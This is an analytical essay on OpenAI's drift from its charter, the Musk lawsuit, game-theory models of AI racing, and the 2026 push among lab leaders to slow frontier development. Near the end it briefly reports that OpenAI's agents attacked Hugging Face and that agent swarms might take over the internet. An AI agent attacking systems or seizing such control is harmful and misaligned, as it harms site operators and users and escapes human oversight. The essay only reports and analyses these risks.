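OpenAI published a charter in 2018 declaring that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and worried that the last stage of development might become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

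OpenAI's charter made a rare promise to stop competing with a rival and start helping it if the rival shared OpenAI's values, was careful and came close to building AGI "before we do". *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited this clause as part of a structure meant to align OpenAI's incentives with a good outcome. But the clause left OpenAI to judge whether a rival met those conditions. Suppose OpenAI and a careful rival each expect to build AGI within two years, and each believes it is slightly ahead. Neither would have to stop, even if both had signed the same charter. The clause could end a race that one side had clearly lost, but it wouldn't require either side to stop in a close race, which is more dangerous.

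It is unclear whether OpenAI's promise to stand aside still holds. The charter was still on its website in mid-2026, but that April, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five principles to guide the company's work and left the clause out. He expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he did not promise that OpenAI would stand aside. Euronews (2026) reported the change as the end of the promise. In the same essay, Altman committed to being transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, yet he did not say whether the clause was still in force.

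A change to OpenAI's mission statement attracted more attention but probably matters less. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the company had removed the word "safely". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the wording year by year and found that the 2024 version cut almost everything except the aim of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's charter had used nearly the same wording as the 2024 version since 2018, when nobody accused the company of abandoning safety. The older statement also said OpenAI had no need to generate financial return, which was no longer true by 2024.

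### A limit on profit that kept rising

By 2017 the founders believed that building AGI would take more money than they could raise from donors. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could sell investors a share of its future profits up to a fixed limit. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, and OpenAI said publicly that the mission would come ahead of returns. *Planning for AGI and beyond* gave the good reason for the limit that investors who could earn unlimited returns might push the company to release something catastrophically dangerous.

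A limit has that effect only if the company could plausibly reach it. According to the order on FindLaw, OpenAI set the total above $250 billion, and investors had to receive that much before the nonprofit shared in what was left. OpenAI also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property from the nonprofit to the new company, though the nonprofit still had legal control after 2019.

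Microsoft's successive deals show how the limit changed.

| Date | Microsoft invested | Most it could receive |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20 per cent a year from 2025 |

The cap's multiple fell from 20 to 6, as one would expect when an investment becomes less risky. The annual increase did more to weaken the cap, because a limit that compounds at 20 per cent a year doubles in about four years and so hardly constrains an investor who waits.

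The first Microsoft deal also conflicted with the aim of open source, because it gave Microsoft the exclusive right to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not open-source it. In March 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had wondered in an email whether the big donors knew of OpenAI's commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open project to gather talent so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

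In February 2022, Altman shared another plan with Microsoft. One of its objectives was to remove the nonprofit from formal control, to reduce "private benefit risk", the legal risk that arises when a charity's work enriches private parties. OpenAI was therefore considering ending the nonprofit's control nine months before ChatGPT gave it a hugely successful product to protect.

### The board that used its power

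The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with it but giving no examples. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Sutskever, who had voted for the removal, said publicly that he regretted his part in it.

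A law firm that OpenAI hired to examine Altman's removal reported in March 2024 that trust between him and the board had broken down. It concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, but that his conduct did not require removing him, and that they had not done so over concerns about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders could not see which statements the directors had found misleading.

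Regardless of what Altman had told the directors, the week showed that they could not control OpenAI without its employees' support. They could dismiss the chief executive, but they could not make anyone work for his successor, and the company was worth little without its researchers. Many employees also stood to gain from a sale of their shares, which was under way at a very high valuation. The structure meant to put the mission first therefore depended on the consent of people with a large financial interest in the for-profit arm.

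More of the directors' reasons came out in April 2026, when Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a 16,000-word investigation in The New Yorker. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), they drew on memos compiled by Sutskever, Dario Amodei and other OpenAI staff, which they described as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some directors took the documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted in his position. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz also discuss safety work at OpenAI and Altman's dealings in the Gulf in a podcast about the article, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026).

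The two men named as writing the memos wrote them for private use while they were Altman's colleagues. By the tests described earlier, that makes the memos better evidence than anything either man might say about him today, now that both have rival companies. But people inside a company have their own quarrels, and someone compiling a file to show dishonesty will leave out the occasions when its subject was frank. The complaints also concern Altman's candour with colleagues. They do not show whether he believes in the mission, since a man may mislead his board to serve a cause he sincerely believes in.

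Altman had to answer such complaints under oath in May. Musk's lawyers cited the New Yorker article and asked him whether he was an honest person. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that he replied "I believe so" and changed his answer to yes when the lawyer pressed him on the phrase. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had described him as telling one person one thing and the next person the opposite. He said he had not seen her testimony or that of other former employees. He answered "I have heard people say that" to the suggestion that business associates had repeatedly called him a liar.

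These replies neither confirm the accusations nor rebut them. Gary Marcus, who has argued for years that Altman should not be trusted, thought the investigation had vindicated his view. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, he also asks whether anyone would want Altman to decide alone whether to release a model that could enable a massive cyberattack or a biological weapon. That question would also be fair to ask about a chief executive with a spotless record. Altman wrote in April that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things. His remedy, quoted by Euronews, was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring.

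### The computing pledge and the leavers' terms

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to study how to control AI much more intelligent than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be spent over four years. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, another researcher. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed insiders, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

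The pledge was less generous than it sounded, because it covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's computing power tripled every year, that amount would be under 1 per cent of the total after three years. A developer that expected to grow quickly could have kept such a promise easily by waiting until it had more computing power. But if the insiders were right, OpenAI let the pledge lapse in the first year, when computing power was scarce and keeping the promise meant taking it from other work.

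The same month, Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never actually taken back anyone's shares, that the provision should not have existed and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. His signature doesn't prove that he knew, since executives sometimes sign papers they have not read closely. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from their promises.

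Daniel Kokotajlo, the earlier example of a costly signal, refused the terms before anyone had told him he could keep his shares. The terms matter beyond his case because they silenced the people best able to say whether OpenAI was keeping its other promises. While the terms were in force, an outsider who heard no complaints from former staff could not tell whether they were satisfied or had agreed not to criticize the company.

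### The 2025 conversion

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to free its business from the nonprofit's control. It dropped that plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a different restructuring in October. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The restructuring removed the cap on profits and gave investors ordinary shares.

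The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and the right to appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general required those directors to consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. A safety committee of the foundation can also stop the release of a model. These powers are strong on paper, but almost the same people sat on both boards at first, so the foundation's directors would mostly have been overruling decisions they had made as directors of the company.

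How much money the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how well OpenAI does. Suppose the old limit had stayed at $250 billion and the nonprofit had been due everything above it.

| Total paid out to owners | Charity's share under a $250 billion cap | Charity's share with 26% of the company |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |
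| $3 trillion | $2.75 trillion | $780 billion |

The new arrangement is better for the charity if OpenAI is moderately successful and much worse if it becomes one of the most valuable companies in history. The table makes the old arrangement look better than it was, because the limits were rising every year and later investors had limits of their own. The charity will also get extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Even so, the charity gave up the most in the future the founders had designed OpenAI for, in which AGI produces enormous wealth.

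### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Musk sued in August 2024. His main claim was that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which requires the recipient to use donated property for the charitable purpose the donor stated. In his account, Altman and Brockman broke the trust by turning OpenAI into a closed, for-profit business. He had no written contract. According to Fortune (2025), when the judge asked why not, his lawyer replied that the relationship had been "built on trust", and she remarked that it was a lot of money to hand over on that basis.

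In March 2025 the judge in Musk's lawsuit refused to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her as calling it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed. But in January 2026 she found enough evidence for a trial. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, OpenAI called the lawsuit baseless and part of Musk's "ongoing pattern of harassment".

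The most damaging evidence came from the autumn of 2017, when the founders were arguing about OpenAI's structure. On 20 September Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to staying, saying he would otherwise be a fool providing free money for a start-up. Altman answered the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman said he too would like to continue with the non-profit structure.

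In his private notes, however, Brockman asked himself in September, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November, after he and Altman had reassured Musk, he wrote that he and Sutskever really wanted a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a public purpose. He did not want to say that they were committed to the nonprofit, and wrote that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected that Musk would correctly say they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit without him. Days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

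The notes also show that Brockman thought taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI formed OpenAI LP sixteen months later, after Musk had left the board, rather than becoming a for-profit within three months. Altman sent Musk a draft of the terms in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019, and Musk answered neither. But the judge found no sign that Altman had told him how high the profit cap was or that nearly everything the charity owned had moved to the new company.

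Musk had his own interests in the dispute over OpenAI's mission. In 2017 he suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would serve "as its cash cow". Early the next year he asked to run OpenAI. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), he wanted either to own most of a new for-profit arm or to have Tesla absorb the whole organisation, and the other founders refused. He founded xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI the next year. OpenAI told the court that he wanted to help his own company. Its lawyers also questioned him about xAI's safety record, and AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* reports that he appeared to admit that xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its own.

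Musk did ask that any damages, which Fortune (2026) put at as much as $134 billion, go to OpenAI's charitable arm and not to him. This removes one selfish motive but not the main one, because taking that much from OpenAI's business and removing its two top executives would have crippled xAI's strongest competitor, whoever received the money. His companies are also suing OpenAI in a separate competition case in Texas, which is due to go to trial on 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026). Musk's rivalry with OpenAI is a reason to doubt his interpretation of events, but it doesn't change what Brockman wrote in 2017.

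The trial did not settle which interpretation was right. Musk had dropped his fraud claims shortly before it began, leaving breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* reports that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. She said there was a "substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

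According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form required jurors to stop once they found the claims late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality", while OpenAI's lead lawyer, Bill Savitt, said it showed that the lawsuit was an after-the-fact contrivance. Musk's description is not quite fair, because time limits protect people from having to defend decisions after memories fade, and he had complained publicly as early as September 2020 that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Savitt's is not quite fair either, because a claim may still be true even if it is filed late.

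Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He could not do so immediately because his competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still open, and a party normally has to wait for a final judgment on all claims in a case. On 19 May he asked the judge to issue a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. When Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* reviewed the case some time after 10 August, she had not done so and he had not filed a notice of appeal. xAI's appeal to the Ninth Circuit this summer concerns trade secrets, not OpenAI's mission. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reports that the judge appointed a mediator in July, so the parties may settle before any court rules on whether OpenAI betrayed its purpose.

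### Bad faith, drift or a need for money

Musk says Altman and Brockman stole a charity. The strongest version of this claim is that they never intended to keep OpenAI charitable. OpenAI says the mission needed capital. A third explanation is that nobody planned the outcome, and each decision loosened the founding limits a little more than the last. These explanations lead to different predictions.

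| Explanation | Private papers from the early years | Later changes | Safeguards that cost little money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad faith from the start | Already contain a plan to profit | Come as soon as the charity has served its purpose | Exist for show |
| Gradual drift | Match the public statements at first, then diverge | Each weakens a limit that the previous one left | Erode with the rest |
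| The mission needed capital | Give the same reasons as the public statements | Go no further than raising money requires | Survive |

The explanation with the least support is that the founders acted in bad faith from the start. In 2015, they discussed safety and public ownership in much the same terms privately as they did publicly. The first private reference to a personal fortune in the judge's account dates from September 2017, almost two years later. Musk's lawyers had access to the defendants' files and good reason to look for earlier evidence, and he then dropped the fraud claims, which would have required proof of dishonest intent. He said he did so to streamline the case, which may be true, since intent is hard to prove even when it exists.

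OpenAI did need money. Microsoft had put in $13.75 billion by the end of 2024, more than 350 times what Musk had given, and nobody has built a frontier model on donations. That need explains the 2019 subsidiary and much of the 2025 conversion. It also fits the founders' discussions in 2017, which began with the cost of AGI and then turned to structure.

The need for money does not explain changes that raised none. Investors did not need OpenAI to threaten departing employees with the loss of their shares. The company could have told Musk the size of the profit cap without losing any of Microsoft's investment, and Altman could have kept the stop-and-assist clause in his 2026 principles. Brockman's notes also fit this explanation badly, because a founder who wanted a for-profit company only to serve the mission had no need to ask what would get him to a billion dollars. The shortfall in computing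 power is weaker evidence, since machines cost money and a company can sincerely believe that its next model needs them more.

Most of the record is consistent with OpenAI's founders starting out sincere and drifting from their mission. OpenAI first capped investors' returns at a fixed multiple, then let the cap rise each year, and then removed it. The charity lost its staff and technology, found in 2023 that it could not use its remaining authority, and nearly lost that authority too under the December 2024 plan. Each step had a respectable reason and would have been easy to accept for someone who had accepted the one before. Drift can still include dishonesty. If Brockman's own description is accurate, he and Altman misled Musk in November 2017, though they had probably meant what they told him two years earlier.

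The explanation may differ from person to person. The notes are Brockman's, and the facts in the January order include nothing comparable from Altman's private papers. Inferring Altman's motives from Brockman's notes is a guess, and so is inferring from Altman's enthusiastic email that he had no doubts.

The foundation's continued control of OpenAI is ambiguous evidence of the founders' intentions. It is what we would expect if they had given up only what they had to for capital, but OpenAI had proposed to end that control and changed course after two attorneys general became involved. The foundation's powers are therefore better evidence of what those officials insisted on than of what the founders intended. A better indication would be a decision by the foundation to stop something profitable without a request from a regulator or pressure from an accident. That would have been hard in 2023,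 and it will be harder once OpenAI has sold shares to the public.

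## Whether well-meaning leaders can slow a race

OpenAI's founders probably drifted from their mission partly because they had to compete for money, staff and computing power. Even if the heads of all frontier developers had kept their original aims and sincerely wanted to avoid a catastrophe, they might still race, because each leader's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do.

### A model of corner-cutting

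*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, representing its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions affect this risk, so a careful team that comes second does not reduce it.

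Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a number μ. When μ is high, capability mostly decides the race, but when μ is low, a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by cutting corners.

The model represents motives as enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. With an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while with an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Even a leader who cares only about humanity has an enmity close to 1 if he or she believes that a rival would hand the technology to a dictator. That leader has as much reason to cut corners as someone who simply wants to win.

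In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to that team. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster for nothing. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

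se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With μ = 1, two teams and an enmity of 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. By a formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had taken full precautions.

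Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

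For a given number of teams, lower enmity reduces the danger whatever the teams know. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but reduces it when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because then only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes could reach the frontier, so the race has far fewer than 72 teams, but the least cautious of them may still decide the outcome.

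Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race is safest when teams don't know how strong they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a particular reason to take risks.

When everyone knows all the capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but only the runner-up's matters here, because the strongest team can take precautions only up to the point where the runner-up would find it worthwhile to undercut it. Suppose the lead is 0.2. If the runner-up's enmity is 1, the winner's safety is 0.2, even if the winner has no enmity at all. If the runner-up's enmity is 0.4, the winner's safety rises to 0.5. Good intentions therefore make this race safer only when the runner-up has them.

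### When rivals can respond

The teams in that model choose once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), economists Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than a firm's top speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both firms care only about profit.

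If the risk is low enough, both firms race. If it is high enough, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep to the pace of safety research out of self-interest. Between these levels, either outcome can be an equilibrium, although both firms would prefer the one where both slow down. In one example in this range, the formulas imply that each firm earns about 16 per cent more if both keep pace with safety from an equal start than if both race. But a firm that is slightly ahead and slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced too.

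The result qualifies the earlier model in two ways. First, sufficiently frightened firms may slow down without any good will, although Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also counted society's losses would do so more readily. Second, openness becomes useful, because the longer a firm can hide its best internal models, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to cheat. Armstrong's teams could use information about a rival only to decide how much to gamble, whereas these firms can use it to hold back only as long as the rival does. Neither model includes measurements of real developers' enmity or of the real chance of disaster, so they are better guides to what makes racing more likely than to how likely it is.

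### Two leaders who would both rather pause

The middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model resembles a simpler game. Alder, the public-spirited developer from an earlier example, now faces Cedar, an equally public-spirited developer. Each must decide whether to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. Alder's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Cedar pauses | Cedar races |
|---|---|---|
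| Alder pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Alder races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both like a joint pause best. Let q be the probability, in Alder's opinion, that Cedar will pause. Pausing is then worth 4q to Alder on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2. Alder should pause only if

4q > q + 2, so q > 2/3.

If Alder thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Cedar will pause, pausing is worth 2.4 and racing is worth 2.6, so Alder races. Cedar reasons the same way and races too. Each gets 2, even though both wanted the outcome worth 4.

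Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. Changing the 3s in the table to 5s would turn this game into a prisoner's dilemma, because racing would then be worth 3q + 2, which is more than 4q even if Alder is certain that Cedar will pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together but anyone who slows alone risks defeat, which is true of both games. The games differ in what a developer would do if it were sure that its rivals had stopped. If it would still race, only a penalty or a binding agreement can help, but if it would stop too, good enough evidence about its rivals might be sufficient.

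Leaders' motives can make a difference here. A leader who wants only to be ahead might value racing past a paused rival at 5. One who subtracts 2 for the danger to everyone else values it at 3, which turns his side of a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But his rival has to believe that he counts that danger. Suppose Alder is 90 per cent sure that Cedar shares its concerns, but thinks that even then Cedar would pause only 70 per cent of the time, because Cedar has its own doubts about Alder. If a selfish Cedar would never pause, q, the chance that Cedar pauses, is 63 per cent. That is too low for Alder to pause, so it races even though Cedar shares its concerns.

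A promise to pause does not solve the problem, because a developer that intends to race would make the same promise. It also gains if its rival pauses, getting 3 instead of 2. Other changes do affect how confident Alder has to be.

| Change to the game | Confidence Alder needs |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Inspectors expose a racing rival early, so pausing alone pays 1 instead of 0 | 50% |
| Alder thinks Cedar's victory would be terrible, so pausing alone pays −4 | 86% |
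| Alder has four independent rivals, any of which can spoil the pause | 90% in each |

The public could therefore judge every leader's motives correctly and trust them all, yet still suffer from a race because the leaders distrust one another. They have reasons for distrust, including Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the memos Amodei helped compile on Altman's alleged deceptions. Even if the accusations are unfair, a rival who believes them will assign a lower value to q.

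People in laboratory races behave much as the two models would suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices on their opponent's last move and on who was ahead, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain the pattern. The participants played a stylised game with no investors, evaluators or staff to answer to, so the experiment is only suggestive about chief executives. But like Armstrong's formula, it suggests that the danger comes from a runner-up desperate to catch up.

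### Anthropic's case for competing

Amodei (2026) argues that a public-spirited leader can have good reason to join a race despite its dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he explains why he thought founding Anthropic would make AI safer. His argument has five premises.

1. The world has "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", so one developer's absence would not prevent it.
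2. The risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and by the societies that govern it.
3. A careful developer can show that responsible practices are possible, "using market-like forces to induce them in the rest of the industry".
4. This influence "works better if you are the leading company".
5. The developer will remain careful when care is expensive, and would stop if it no longer believed that it could build AI safely.

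He concludes that such a company could make the overall risk lower than it would be without the company. He calls the process a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

The first premise is plausible, but it leaves out how a newcomer affects the race. In the simplest version of Armstrong's model, with μ and enmity both at 1, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds that faster development gives researchers less time to study AI at each level of capability, so they will probably have made less progress on safety before reaching the next level. In the blog post *Two Anthropics*, Dubach objects that a laboratory founded to raise its rivals' standards became the most aggressive frontier developer.

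Amodei accepts part of this objection, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but replies that Anthropic improves the race by more than it worsens it. In the model with three teams, the chance of disaster returns to 50 per cent if everyone's enmity falls from 1 to two-thirds. To offset its own entry, the newcomer would therefore have to make all its rivals mind losing about a third less, or improve their precautions in some other way. Anthropic's entry may also have added less to the race than a whole extra team would, since its founders would presumably have strengthened OpenAI had they stayed there.

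Critics of the second premise doubt that careful work is enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says Amodei has to believe that good management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, and that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Anthropic's head of alignment science has said that the company does not yet know how to control superintelligence. If nobody does, a careful developer might lose control of it too. Amodei's promise to stop would then be essential, but Mowshowitz cannot see how Amodei would learn in time that he needed to stop.

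The third premise is the best supported. Amodei says thousands of people have gone through Anthropic's recruitment, and that many joined because of a particular responsible practice. He asks those who accept an offer to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some recruits give whatever reason they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also thinks the "top" in "race to the top" is far too low. Bad practices can spread the same way. Four developers, including Anthropic, have weakened their pledges to pause, which may be an example.

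Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company that isn't leading can still influence the others, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz uses this concession against him. Armstrong's formula supports Mowshowitz when the gap is small, because a careful runner-up puts less pressure on the leader to cut corners. A careful developer with a huge lead would also be safe, since its safety rises with its lead. But according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A lead that small gives a developer little room for caution.

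### Every founder's argument

The fifth premise depends on the founders' judgement of themselves, and other founders have judged themselves just as favourably. OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to develop AGI. Amodei and his colleagues then left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Musk, who had also left, founded xAI. Each departure added another developer to the race. If five developers each think they are the most careful, at least four are wrong. A developer cannot tell whether it is one of them by checking its own sincerity, because people can sincerely overestimate their own side, as the students did in the motorcycle case.

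One of the five may still be right, even though the argument is popular. Outsiders can compare records instead of intentions, and Anthropic's C+ was the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's July index. That grade gives some support to the claim that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, but much less to the claim that it is careful enough.

### Whether investors keep only the racers

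Even a founder who judged himself correctly would need investors' money. Dubach traces Anthropic's growth from a $124 million funding round in May 2021 to a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at its share sale in November. Investors put in such sums because they expect a return. A developer that slows down earns less, so it raises less, buys fewer chips and falls behind. On this view, only companies that put profit first will eventually remain at the frontier, even if no leader changes his mind.

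Small differences in growth rates lead to large gaps in spending if they persist. Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion on computing this year. One triples its spending every year, while the other pauses often enough that its spending grows only 2.4-fold a year. After four years, the first is spending $81 billion a year and the second about $33 billion.

This mechanism removes careful developers only if care costs more than it brings in, and so far it has not removed Anthropic. Customers and recruits who value caution may offset some of the cost. Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's latest delay. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after Amodei announced that it had postponed work on its next model. But that was one morning's trading in a volatile new stock, and some buyers may have welcomed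 the prospect of laws that would hold back Anthropic's rivals.

Leaders can also shield themselves from investors. Anthropic's founders and its trust can outvote the new shareholders, and Altman decided not to take OpenAI public in 2026. Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026) quotes him saying that "given everything happening with safety", it would have been "an ill-advised moment to go public". But voting control cannot make anyone buy the next issue of shares, and OpenAI's private investors want returns too. The argument that only profit-maximisers survive is therefore too strong as a prediction about this year's decisions. It is more persuasive over several years, because the need for investment limits how long a careful developer can go slowly while its rivals do not.

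### The summer letter and the September agreement

In 2026 the leaders began saying publicly that they would rather slow down together. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July. According to Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier developers had signed it by early August, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes the letter's central complaint, that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

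The signatories were describing an assurance problem, but they asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorsed the request and pointed out that it was not yet a call to change the pace. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that pacing was "in everyone's interest".

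Some critics suspected the signatories of wanting publicity or favourable regulation. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) replied that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. He may well be right. A sincere signature shows that someone would like a joint slowdown, as Alder and Cedar both did, but it is little evidence of whether that person's company would slow down first.

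Pachocki went further in early September. *pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down now: AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk because current models gave researchers so much to study.

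He proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In terms of the game, the first step would give developers better evidence about their rivals, and the other two would bring those rivals into a joint pause. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which does not by itself slow development.

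Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match that commitment. A day later, he added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin (The Indian Express, *Should frontier AI development slow down?*). Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis also supported a slower pace. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories set aside years of feuds in nine hours.

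This was Amodei's Race to the Top at its most effective, since Anthropic moved first and its main competitor followed within hours. But Altman had matched the part of the plan that would slow development the least. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk also had a commercial reason to support Amodei. Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

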